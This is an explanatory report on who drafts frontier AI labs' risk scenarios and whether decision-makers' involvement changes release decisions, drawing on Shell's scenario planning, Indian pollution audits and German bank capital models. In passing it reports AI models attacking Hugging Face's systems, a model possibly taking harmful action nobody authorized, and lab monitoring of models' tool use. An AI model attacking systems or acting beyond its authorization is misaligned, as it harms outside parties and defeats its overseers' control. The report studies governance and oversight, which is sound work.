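# Does involving decision-makers in building risk scenarios change what frontier AI labs do?

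## Who writes a lab's risk scenarios and what counts as a changed decision

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Before the company trains a model further, releases it or decides how heavily to guard it, its staff write risk scenarios, which describe sequences of events through which the model could contribute to a catastrophe. In this debate, a decision-maker is someone who can approve, delay or stop training, a release or a safeguard, rather than only advise on it. Decision-makers rely partly on the scenarios. They could write the scenarios themselves or leave the work to other staff or outsiders, and people disagree about which arrangement makes a lab more likely to act on a real danger.

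### One decision: OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI faced such a decision in August 2026 over Astra, a model then in development. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had decided in advance that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when a user supplies only the goal. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

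After more tests, OpenAI concluded on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model did meet the Critical level. It said severe harm could come from a malicious person using Astra to mount attacks, or from Astra taking harmful action that nobody had authorized. By then OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections against both. It judged the protections sufficient and released the model two days later, as it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026).

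Each step depended on something people had written: a definition of the Critical level, a list of two routes to harm, and an argument that the safeguards covered them. With another definition or a third route, OpenAI might have decided differently on the same test results.

### Threat models, thresholds, risk reports and safety cases

A threat model is a detailed risk scenario. "Someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon" is a scenario, and a threat model adds who that person is, how they proceed, what abilities they have and what defenses they face. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's rulebook for catastrophic risk. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, and asks whether a model could replace a specialist whose expertise is shared by perhaps a few hundred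 people in the world. If Anthropic had assumed a poorer team, the same model with the same test scores could fall on the other side of the risk threshold.

That line is a threshold, a level of capability or risk that a lab sets in advance and ties to a stated response. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of three early policies by the evaluation group METR, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fell short. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, now uses two thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. Anthropic ties the response less tightly to a threshold. It plans to keep certain protections in any case, but beyond those its policy calls for "a strong argument" that catastrophic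 harm remains unlikely. The policy offers this as a recommendation to the whole industry, one that Anthropic cannot promise to follow alone. Whoever writes such an argument has more discretion than someone applying a fixed measure.

Anthropic publishes its conclusions every three to six months in a risk report, which assesses the catastrophic risk from its models. Each report must cover the threat models, the evidence about what Anthropic's models can do and tend to do, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. OpenAI reports on each model separately. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on threat modeling, safeguards and use of the model inside the company.

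A safety case is harder to write because it requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy one. The writer's interest in the outcome is more of a worry in a safety case than in a risk report, because the writer starts from the claim that the system is safe and has to defend it, while a risk report can conclude that the danger is large. OpenAI does not yet claim to meet this standard. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it called for structured safety documentation before any lab continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does),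 and treated full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

### Who drafts, who reviews and who signs

Under the Anthropic policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, the company's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps, and trusted outsiders usually comment as well. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps oversee the company. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar dangers, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

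Outsiders play a smaller part, later in the process. In an external review, an outsider judges an assessment that the lab wrote. Anthropic must obtain one only when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version also omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log, the trust can also request a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. An independent assessment differs from a review because the outsider builds it from evidence instead of starting from the lab's argument.

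OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different functions, judges whether safeguards are adequate. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its advice can range from approving deployment to requesting more evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2025) says was formed in May 2024, oversees the decision. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit on whose board the committee's members sit, says the committee's responsibilities cover safety practices across all of OpenAI. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of AI companies' safety practices by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the advisory group.

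It is less clear who drafts the scenarios at OpenAI. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written partly to satisfy Californian and European law, describes "structured processes" for developing risk scenarios and threat models but doesn't name a team responsible for them. It says OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for input. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risk, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this, but nobody disputes that senior staff now divide the work by subject. A spokesperson quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. If Constantin is right that no single team has an overview of the risks, scenarios that span several subjects could suffer most, such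 as one in which a model uses its hacking skill without permission.

Google DeepMind's arrangements are less clear. According to the company's framework, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The quoted passage lists three councils as examples but doesn't specify which of them decides or who drafts the plan. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body has authority, although it credited the company with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used internally.

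Authorship means control over which scenarios the text considers, what it concludes and what it leaves out, so a person can share in it without writing a line. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer do not draft risk reports, but they decide whether the assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the trust. Because the policy lists the threat models that every report must cover, on paper they have more say over that list than over the first draft of any report.

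### Five degrees of involvement

"Involving" a decision-maker can mean anything from sending a document to handing over the pen.

| Degree | What the decision-maker does | What it could look like at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Receives a finished scenario | A board member reads an approved risk report |
| Working through | Makes choices inside a scenario that others wrote | Executives spend a day rehearsing their response to the theft of a model |
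| Reviewing | Comments on a draft and can send it back | A chief executive rules on whether a risk report is adequate |
| Co-writing | Chooses scenarios and settles conclusions together with specialists | A head of research and a biosecurity team draft a threat model together |
| Writing | Controls the text | An executive decides which dangers to cover and writes the account |

The rehearsal in the second row is a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which people play roles in an unfolding scenario and decide what to do.

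Much of the evidence cited for building scenarios comes from reading them or working through them. Managers can learn a lot from scenarios they had no hand in writing, so even if these findings are sound, they may be weak evidence about the effect of authorship. Decision-makers can weaken a text as soon as they review it, but the ownership effect, the tendency to value or support something more because one helped make it, presumably requires contributing more than a signature. A lab whose executives only review scenarios could therefore run much of the risk of interference and get little of the commitment.

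### A ladder of changes

An assessment can change what a lab does at four levels, each usually more expensive than the one below.

The lowest level of change is a change in wording. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company was not slowing development broadly.

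A lab's tests come next. OpenAI feared that a public hacking benchmark had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a private one from 20 newer flaws. OpenAI also uses red teams, whose job is to attack a system, plan or argument to find its faults. A red team can be internal, meaning it works for the lab, or external.

Among changed decisions, a change to safeguards ranks above a change to tests. After August 7, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, while its earlier rule had covered only reinforcement learning and evaluations. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

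Decisions about release and training are at the top level. OpenAI, for example, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and restarted a large run only on August 28. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own protections, so even this level includes several decisions.

Changes at the lower levels are easier to observe because labs publish their wording and many of their test results, and anyone can compare one edition of a report with the next. A training run that never started leaves no such record, and an outsider cannot measure a delay without knowing the original date. Motives are also hard to determine. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model it called "Model 2", but a company can keep a model to itself for reasons of safety, cost or product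 planning. Researchers who study risk assessment will therefore tend to find changed sentences and added tests, and a shortage of documented changes to releases is weak evidence that none took place.

A change that follows a warning may have another cause. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI's models had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI gave both that incident and the warning about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. No outsider can say how long the company would have paused for the warning alone. The extra monitoring is easier to link to the warning, because OpenAI dates it to the judgment of August 7, but the same test results might have alarmed executives even without a written threshold. Sometimes a risk report is written after the decision it discusses. Anthropic's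 reports, for example, must cover certain internal deployments that took place since the previous report. The most convincing evidence would be a record of a dated plan, then a warning, then a change of plan, with no incident, rival launch or new law in between.

### Noticing and acting

Suppose that a hazard is real. Before an assessment of it can change a decision, two things have to happen in turn, and their chances multiply:

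**Chance that a real hazard changes a decision = N × A**

N is the chance that the assessment identifies the hazard and rates it correctly, and A is the chance that those in charge then act. N refers to the final text, so if an executive softens a specialist's correct draft, the failure counts against N.

Suppose, for illustration, that specialists working alone catch half of the real hazards (N = 0.5) and executives act on 40 percent of those (A = 0.4), so that one real hazard in five changes a decision. Suppose also that involving executives in the writing raises A to 0.6. The share of real hazards that change a decision then rises to 24 percent if N falls to 0.4, but drops to 18 percent if N falls to 0.3. With A up by half, involvement leaves the lab better off as long as N stays above two thirds of its former value.

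However, A has no single value. An executive who readily approves another test may resist canceling a release, so any estimate of A has to specify the level of change. The expression also omits false alarms and hazards that reach a lab in other ways, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

People who want decision-makers involved argue that someone who has helped to work out a danger should understand it better and be readier to act on it. People who want the writing kept independent argue that anyone who would lose from a delay has a reason to overlook the danger or play it down. People who emphasize authority and incentives also focus on whether labs act, but they think this depends on who has the power to stop a model and what they would lose by stopping it, regardless of who wrote the scenario.

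## The case for involving decision-makers: Shell's scenario planning

The classic argument for involving decision-makers comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which began to replace forecasts with scenarios in the early 1970s. Pierre Wack, an economist, ran the business environment division of Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981. Drawing on that experience, Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that an accurate warning has little effect until it changes how managers believe the world works.

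Shell's scenarios described whole futures for the oil business, including good ones, so only some count as risk scenarios. The main one was a warning that producing countries would restrict the oil supply and prices would jump. Arab producers imposed an embargo in October 1973 and prices did jump, so the case offers an unusual chance to see what managers do with a warning that turns out to be right.

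### Scenarios that top managers could not use

Since 1965 Shell had planned with a computerized system that covered the next six years. Its designers had implicitly assumed that existing trends would continue. Oil projects run for longer than six years, so Shell also had staff look ahead to 1985 and 2000. They concluded that spare capacity would soon run out and that the world would depend on the Gulf for extra oil, while Gulf governments would have good reasons to limit production. Forecasts of steady growth did not help Shell plan for such a future, and in 1971 it began to experiment with scenarios.

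The planners' first set contained four scenarios. In one, existing trends continued. In another, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled the tax they took on oil. In a third, economic growth halved, and in the last, demand moved from oil to coal and nuclear power. Each scenario was internally consistent and included figures, but Shell's top managers could not draw any strategy from them.

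Wack attributed this to the scenarios, which gave managers a range of outcomes but no basis for judging between them, rather than to a dislike of uncertainty. The same managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling for oil that might not be there. For those decisions, they had geological theory, comparable fields and familiar ways to spread the risk.

### The 1972 set and the managers who did not act

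The planners went back and studied what each producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves, but in most of the scenarios it would earn more than it could usefully spend, so its government had little reason to pump as much as the oil companies were counting on. Iran could spend the money, but once its reserves began to shrink, higher prices would suit it better than higher production. After similar work on the importing countries, they decided that some outcomes they had treated as uncertain were close to inevitable.

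In September 1972 Shell's planners showed top management six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply was disrupted around 1975, when a price agreement with the producing countries was due for renegotiation. The three versions differed in whether markets, governments or nobody solved the problem.

Wack called the B family "challenge scenarios". They assumed, as the managers did, that there would be enough oil, and spelled out what else would have to be true. One version required about ten years of low economic growth, just as a boom was starting. Another, which the planners nicknamed "three miracles", had three requirements. Oil companies had to find enough new oil in every major region, and Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 percent chance on its own. (With three regions and independent odds, the chance of success in all of them would be under 3 percent.) Producing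 countries had to deplete their most valuable resource to suit their customers. With no spare capacity left, the world also had to avoid wars, accidents and unexpected peaks in demand. In the last version the world muddled through, which the planners admitted they could not justify rationally.

This was a clever way to argue with skeptics, because a manager who rejected the planners' forecast still had to look at the conditions attached to his own. Wack thought the presentation held top managers' attention mainly because the B family of scenarios "destroyed the ground many of them had chosen ...". The managers decided to extend scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of the main oil-importing countries informally.

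The planners then presented the scenarios to the next tier of management in long meetings that seemed to go well. Over the following months, Wack found that "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centers were acting on the scenarios and preparing for a disruption.

In terms of N × A, the planners had noticed the hazard (N), but at most a third of the people who could act on it did so (A). Even a rough figure for A is rare in cases where the warning was sound. However, Wack does not explain how he counted, what made a decision center "critical" or how much preparation was enough, so the figure is best read as an insider's estimate. Some of that third may also have had other reasons to prepare.

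### Rebuilding the managers' picture of the world

Wack's explanation was that every manager has a mental model of the world, which he called a "microcosm", and considers only the options that make sense within it. Companies have such models too. During a sabbatical in Japan, Wack noticed that Nippon Steel and the French steelmaker Usinor had different priorities because they saw the steel market differently, though each behaved rationally given its own view. A Shell manager who assumed that demand for oil always grows could find a shortage scenario plausible, even fascinating, and still keep ordering refineries.

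If this is right, adding evidence to the document will not help much. Managers first have to recognize their own assumptions in a scenario and see why those assumptions fail. They then have to build new ones before different decisions will look sensible to them.

For 1973 the planners therefore aimed to change how critical decision-makers saw the world, rather than to produce a good document. They dropped the B family and made the disruption their baseline. Because the economy was booming and managers were still optimistic, the planners also added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. A new oil facility took about 5 years to bring into service and about 15 to pay off, so managers could use these scenarios to work out how much they would regret having prepared too early.

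The planners also explained what the disruption would mean for each group's business. They told exploration managers to expect to lose most of their concessions. They told refining and marketing managers that their industry would soon become a low-growth one, in which a company that had built too much could no longer rely on a year or two of rising demand to recover.

Wack thought that building the new model was "the responsibility of the managers themselves", and that the planners' job was to win the managers' participation and give them good material. When managers ignored a scenario in later years, he blamed the planners for missing the managers' deepest concerns.

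The same argument applies to a frontier lab. Suppose an executive believes that any weakness in a model's safeguards can be fixed in a few weeks. Specialists could keep adding evidence to a threat model without addressing that belief. On Wack's view, they would do better to find out what the executive assumes, list everything that would have to go right for the assumption to hold, and have the executive work out what follows for the training schedule.

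### Learning by playing and by building

Arie de Geus, a later head of planning at Shell, took the idea further in "Planning as Learning", a 1988 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. Its central claim, which the book chapter *Planning* quotes, is that the real purpose of planning is to change decision-makers' mental models rather than to make plans. According to *Learning as the Essence of Decision-Taking Processes*, a page on de Geus's website, many of his Shell colleagues doubted that the verb "to learn" applied to high-level decisions.

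In De Geus's best-known example, Shell's planners offered managers a scenario of $15 oil in 1984, when the price was $28 a barrel. The managers replied that they would think about it once somebody told them when the price would fall, how far and for how long. So the planners turned the scenario into a game. The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* recounts that in 1985 they asked top managers to imagine that it was April 1986 and oil had dropped to $16, and to work out what governments, competitors and Shell would do. The managers no longer had to agree that the fall was likely before they could think about it. They were working through a scenario that somebody else had written, as executives do in a tabletop exercise.

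Shell also ran an internal consultancy that came closer to shared authorship, which de Geus describes in *Strategy Reviews as Learning* (undated). Two consultants promised anonymity to 15 to 25 people in and around a business unit and interviewed them, usually about a problem the unit had failed to solve for some time. They sorted the answers into things people wanted done, beliefs that nobody questioned, and dilemmas that split the management team. They then presented the results to the team, whose members wrote their ideas on magnetic hexagons and arranged them on a whiteboard until they had a shared map of the problem. Ideally, the team then turned the map into a computer model and experimented with it.

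De Geus warned against letting a specialist finish the model alone. Senior managers disliked sitting through the technical work, and modelers preferred to do it without them, but a team might not recognize a model from the "back room" as its own. It would then play to win rather than to learn. This is the most direct support in the Shell material for having decision-makers help build the model, but it is a practitioner's judgment. De Geus did not compare teams that built their own models with teams that received one, though psychologists have tested the ownership effect in experiments.

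In four years the consultants worked with about 40 operating companies and business units, and teams carried out many difficult decisions afterwards. But when Shell checked two or three years later, it found no trace of the more disciplined methods the consultants had taught. The decisions are limited evidence of what would happen at an AI lab, because the units had asked for help, paid for it and chosen a problem they already wanted to solve, unlike a lab executive facing an unwelcome warning. The finding that the methods did not last applies more readily to labs. If involvement improves only the decision at hand, a lab would have to involve its executives again for every new threat model, and a single workshop would achieve little.

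### Scenarios for particular people

Some planners now design scenarios around the people who will use them. *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that in effect turns Wack's challenge scenarios into a routine. Planners start from the "ghost scenario", the unstated future on which a company's leaders have already based their strategy. They identify its assumptions from interviews and company documents, agree with senior management on a few to challenge, and build alternative scenarios around those.

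At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners listed 15 assumptions and narrowed them down with the management team. Twenty senior staff from departments such as procurement and marketing then worked on them for two days. The strategy team, which had thought of climate change mainly as a reason to cut emissions, ended up with a scenario in which it damaged the crops Fazer depends on and the countermeasures fell short. At Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, the strategy director picked two assumptions with senior management's approval, one about AI's effect on demand for workers and the other about the government's likely role in the labor market. In March 2025 the executive team used the resulting scenarios to test a draft strategy.

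Ramírez and colleagues report that executives questioned things they had taken for granted and saw the main uncertainties more clearly, but do not report that either company dropped or delayed an investment. Two of the four authors work for the companies, and the study does not compare them with a similar company that planned differently. The executives also approve the list of their own assumptions that planners may challenge, which weakens the method. A lab that borrowed it would need someone who could keep an assumption on the list when an executive wanted it removed.

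### Who held the pen at Shell

In Wack's account, Shell's planners chose the scenarios, did the research and wrote the text, and managers used this material to rebuild their own view of the business. Shell's experience in the 1970s is therefore evidence for engaging decision-makers with scenarios, but much weaker evidence for having them write the scenarios. A lab could accept Wack's whole account and still leave its threat models to specialists, as long as executives had to work with the results.

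The distance between planners and managers may even have helped. The planners wrote the "three miracles" scenario to show managers that their optimism was untenable, and the managers probably wouldn't have written it themselves.

Managers' influence on the text grew over time. Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, drew on interviews with almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team for *Living in the Futures* (2013). They found that top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, partly, some people said, because the planners had not listened to executives' concerns. Kees van der Heijden, who took over the team in 1988, made long interviews with Shell's leaders a standard first step, and his successor conducted more than 100 of them, each lasting three or four hours. After that, leaders seldom dismissed a scenario as irrelevant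 or too dangerous to share, although they sometimes asked for a rewrite. Wilkinson and Kupers mention the rewrites only in passing, but a leader who could get one helped shape the text.

### How much did the scenarios change?

Wack says that the 1973 scenarios succeeded where the earlier ones had failed. He also says of managers who still had doubts that the events of October 1973 "soon made them believers." The redesigned scenarios had been in use for months at most when the embargo began, and he gives no later count to compare with the earlier figure of one third. His account therefore doesn't show how many managers changed course because of the redesign and how many because of the events themselves. He also doesn't compare Shell with an oil company that had no scenarios.

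Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and worked on the scenario team for more than five years, remembers some of it differently. Jefferson (2022) reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that the highest oil price in any scenario in the planners' January 1973 book was $6.15 a barrel. The actual price soon reached about $11. Wack presents "the Rapids", a stretch of white water that Shell would have to navigate, as the central image of the 1973 redesign. According to Jefferson, the term first appeared in a book dated October 1974, a year after the embargo. If he is right, hindsight partly shaped Wack's neat sequence of failure, redesign and success.

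Jefferson does credit the scenarios with changing decisions, mostly by discouraging heavy investment. In 1981, for example, senior managers in oil refining were pressing their planners to justify expansion. Jefferson, then a planner for Shell's European business, used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk them out of it. This ranks high on the report's ladder of changes because it stopped a plan that people with authority wanted. It is also a case of a planner persuading managers with a scenario they had not written.

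Acting on a scenario can also be a mistake. The early planners expected higher oil prices to favor coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a company developing a new kind of nuclear reactor. Shell sold its stake in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built profitably.

Wilkinson and Kupers asked whether Shell's scenarios had led to better decisions. They answered yes for scenarios about a single project, country or investment, and "only indirectly" for the global ones that made Shell famous. They found no solid example of Shell anticipating events better than its competitors, not even the oil crises of the 1970s. They report that the company came close to shutting down the scenario operation at least three times. Both are sympathetic to scenario planning, so their admission of its limits carries some weight. Their finding about the narrower scenarios also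 counts in favor of the narrow threat models that labs write, which resemble those scenarios more than the global ones.

### Carbon dioxide

Shell's record on climate change raises a different problem, because the hazard was largely missing from its scenarios. In *Ghost in a Shell*, the historian Jenny Andersson (2021) examined Wack's papers at Oxford's Saïd Business School and found almost no mention of the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels. She concluded that the planners did not use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide until the late 1980s. A confidential 1988 report on the greenhouse effect is not in the archive.

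By Jefferson's account, the gap was slightly shorter. Shell completed an internal study of the greenhouse effect in November 1985, and its British company included a section on climate change in the scenarios it issued in October 1986. But Shell had helped fund a scientific workshop on the carbon cycle in 1977, so some people in the company knew of the subject long before it appeared in the scenarios.

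Wack's advice to start from managers' deepest concerns may be part of the reason. Planners who follow it will find it hard to raise a hazard that managers do not yet worry about. Sustainability entered the scenarios after Lo van Wachem, the chairman of Shell's committee of managing directors, asked for it in the mid-1980s. A decision-maker can therefore do a lot to widen the agenda, but planners may leave a subject out for a long time before one takes an interest in it.

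The archive does not show that managers kept climate change out of the scenarios. Andersson says the papers neither prove nor disprove that Shell worked against early warnings, and the planners may have overlooked the subject themselves. They had other blind spots. In March 1976 Jefferson came to suspect that the Shah of Iran would be overthrown, as happened three years later, but only one colleague on the scenario team agreed. Leaving the text to specialists would not have guaranteed a high N either.

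The two hazards also differed in who they would hurt. An oil embargo threatened Shell's own business, while most of the damage from carbon dioxide falls on other people. Wack's success story is therefore about the kind of danger managers have most reason to take seriously. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could ruin the lab that built it, but most of the victims would be outsiders, so the lab's situation is somewhere between Shell's two cases.

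In the archive, Andersson also found a 1979 paper on large industrial projects in which Shell's planners suggested involving local people in the planning, partly to overcome their resistance. If taking part makes people more willing to support something, whoever designs the process can use that to win support for a project as easily as for a precaution.

### The reply from Russian gas

A defender of Shell's method can answer that scenarios should be judged by how well managers respond to events, including events nobody foresaw. Vecchiato (2019), in *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, makes this case by studying Shell's business in Russia between 1994 and 2016, using company documents and 26 interviews. By this time Shell's top managers, including the chief executive, were helping to build the scenarios, so the example is closer to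 shared authorship than anything in Wack's account.

In the early 2000s the managers compared opposing beliefs about whether oil would remain the main fuel or gas would overtake it, and whether Vladimir Putin's new government would welcome foreign companies or try to control them. They did not anticipate several of the events that followed. The state gave Gazprom, a gas company it controlled, a monopoly on gas exports. The police arrested the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky. The expected cost of Sakhalin II, Shell's oil and gas project, doubled to $20 billion, and in September 2006 the government suspended the environmental licenses that Shell needed to finish its pipelines.

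Vecchiato argues that the managers coped because the scenarios had already convinced them that success would depend on pipelines and plants for liquefying gas, and that the Russian government was the main obstacle to building them. Before starting the gas phase of the project in May 2003, they obtained a letter from the government promising to honor Shell's contract. After the suspension in 2006, they agreed in less than three months to a deal that gave Gazprom control and halved Shell's stake to 27.5 percent, and analysts criticized Shell for giving in. Exports began in 2009, and for almost a decade no other foreign company produced and exported gas from Russia. ExxonMobil, which had a neighboring project, resisted Gazprom and was still bargaining over its gas in late 2017.

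Unlike most studies of scenarios, this case offers real decisions with dates, but their link to the scenarios is weaker. Since the managers had described both a friendly government and a hostile one, they were bound to have a scenario that fitted. A company with suspended licenses also has obvious reasons to settle, whether or not it has planned for the dispute. The 2003 letter is better evidence because Shell asked for it months before Khodorkovsky's arrest, although proposed Russian laws had already alarmed its executives in 2002. ExxonMobil is only one rival to compare with Shell, and it had different fields and a different Russian partner.

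Vecchiato is also generous in crediting scenarios with preparing Shell for the 1973 crisis. The study cites a gas plant in Brunei that opened in 1972. But by Wack's own estimate, a new oil facility took about five years to bring into service, so Shell probably committed to the plant before it had any scenarios.

Vecchiato acknowledges the limits of a single case and warns that managers tend to hold strong beliefs about whatever they predict through scenarios, which slows the company's adaptation if those beliefs are wrong. At a lab, executives who had spent weeks building a threat model around criminals stealing an AI model might act quickly on signs of theft but be slow to notice the AI model itself doing something unauthorized.

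## The case for outside authors: conflicts of interest in risk assessment

Shell's managers stood to gain from a correct forecast of the oil price, even an unwelcome one. A lab executive who concludes that a model is too dangerous to release gives up revenue and perhaps a lead over competitors, even if the conclusion is right. Because of this difference, people who want outsiders to write risk scenarios argue that anyone who would lose by giving a warning will soften it, often without noticing.

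In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a "structural conflict of interest" at the labs, which race to build capable models while also judging whether those models are too risky to release. They say this pressures safety staff to narrow an assessment or approve it early. They also warn of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. Several authors themselves work for organizations that assess AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits.

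Involving decision-makers may raise the chance that they act (A) but lower the chance that the scenarios include the true hazard (N). Whether this increases N × A depends partly on how much a conflict of interest lowers N. Nobody has measured this at a lab, but economists have measured similar effects in factories and banks.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence comes from a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a firm that they choose and pay. The firm visits the plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the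 regulator.

As safeguards, the court required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban firms for false reports. Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably weren't taking the measurements at all.

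The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new arrangement and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old arrangement (240 plants) | New arrangement (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
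| Who checked | The regulator, in theory | Engineering colleges, which remeasured a random fifth of readings unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured a sample of plants audited under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported 7 percent of plants as over the legal limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found 59 percent over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the colleges' measurements. Under the new arrangement, the gap was about 5 points.

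Better auditors do not explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and over the whole trial, firms that did so were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant had not hired them. Duflo and colleagues contrast this with an argument by Bazerman and others that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, at least, auditors became much more honest when they had a financial incentive to be. But an auditor who invents a reading presumably knows it, so although the trial is strong evidence that people soften warnings for money, it is weak evidence that they do so without noticing.

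About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement, but part of that difference came from a few very dirty plants in the other group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the cuts came mainly from the worst polluters. Those plants were the most likely to be penalized if auditors reported honestly, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

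Some plants acted on the audits even though they had no part in producing them and no reason to feel attached to them. An honest report can therefore change behavior without any ownership effect, at least when a regulator is ready to punish what it reveals.

The researchers tested the reforms as one package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Checking and rewards may have mattered as well as the choice of auditor. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonuses began. Auditors under the old arrangement were also more accurate when the colleges had recently checked one of their plants, perhaps because they realized they could be checked again.

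### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank estimating the risk of its own loans is a closer parallel to a lab writing its own risk report. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses, and they generally prefer to hold less of it. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could calculate how much capital it needed from its own estimate of each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital required.

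Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how using banks' own risk estimates to set their capital requirements affected those estimates. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in their data adopted this approach, but these were the largest and made about half the loans. Supervisors had to approve the banks' models and did so one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank used its own estimates to set capital requirements for some loans but not others.

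This made it possible to compare banks that lent to the same firm when only one had approval to use its estimate for capital purposes. Because both banks were predicting the same event, their estimates should have been similar, but estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower when capital depended on them. Losses on those loans were no lower. Behn and colleagues calculated that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed 34.7 billion euros more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent. The understatement was larger at banks that were short of capital, and under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs.

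Banks do not seem to have deliberately lowered old estimates, because the figures for existing borrowers did not fall when their loans moved to the new approach. The problem was worse for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues say their findings are not about outright fraud and call the effect "akin to Goodhart's law", the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. This is closer than the Gujarat case to people softening a warning without noticing.

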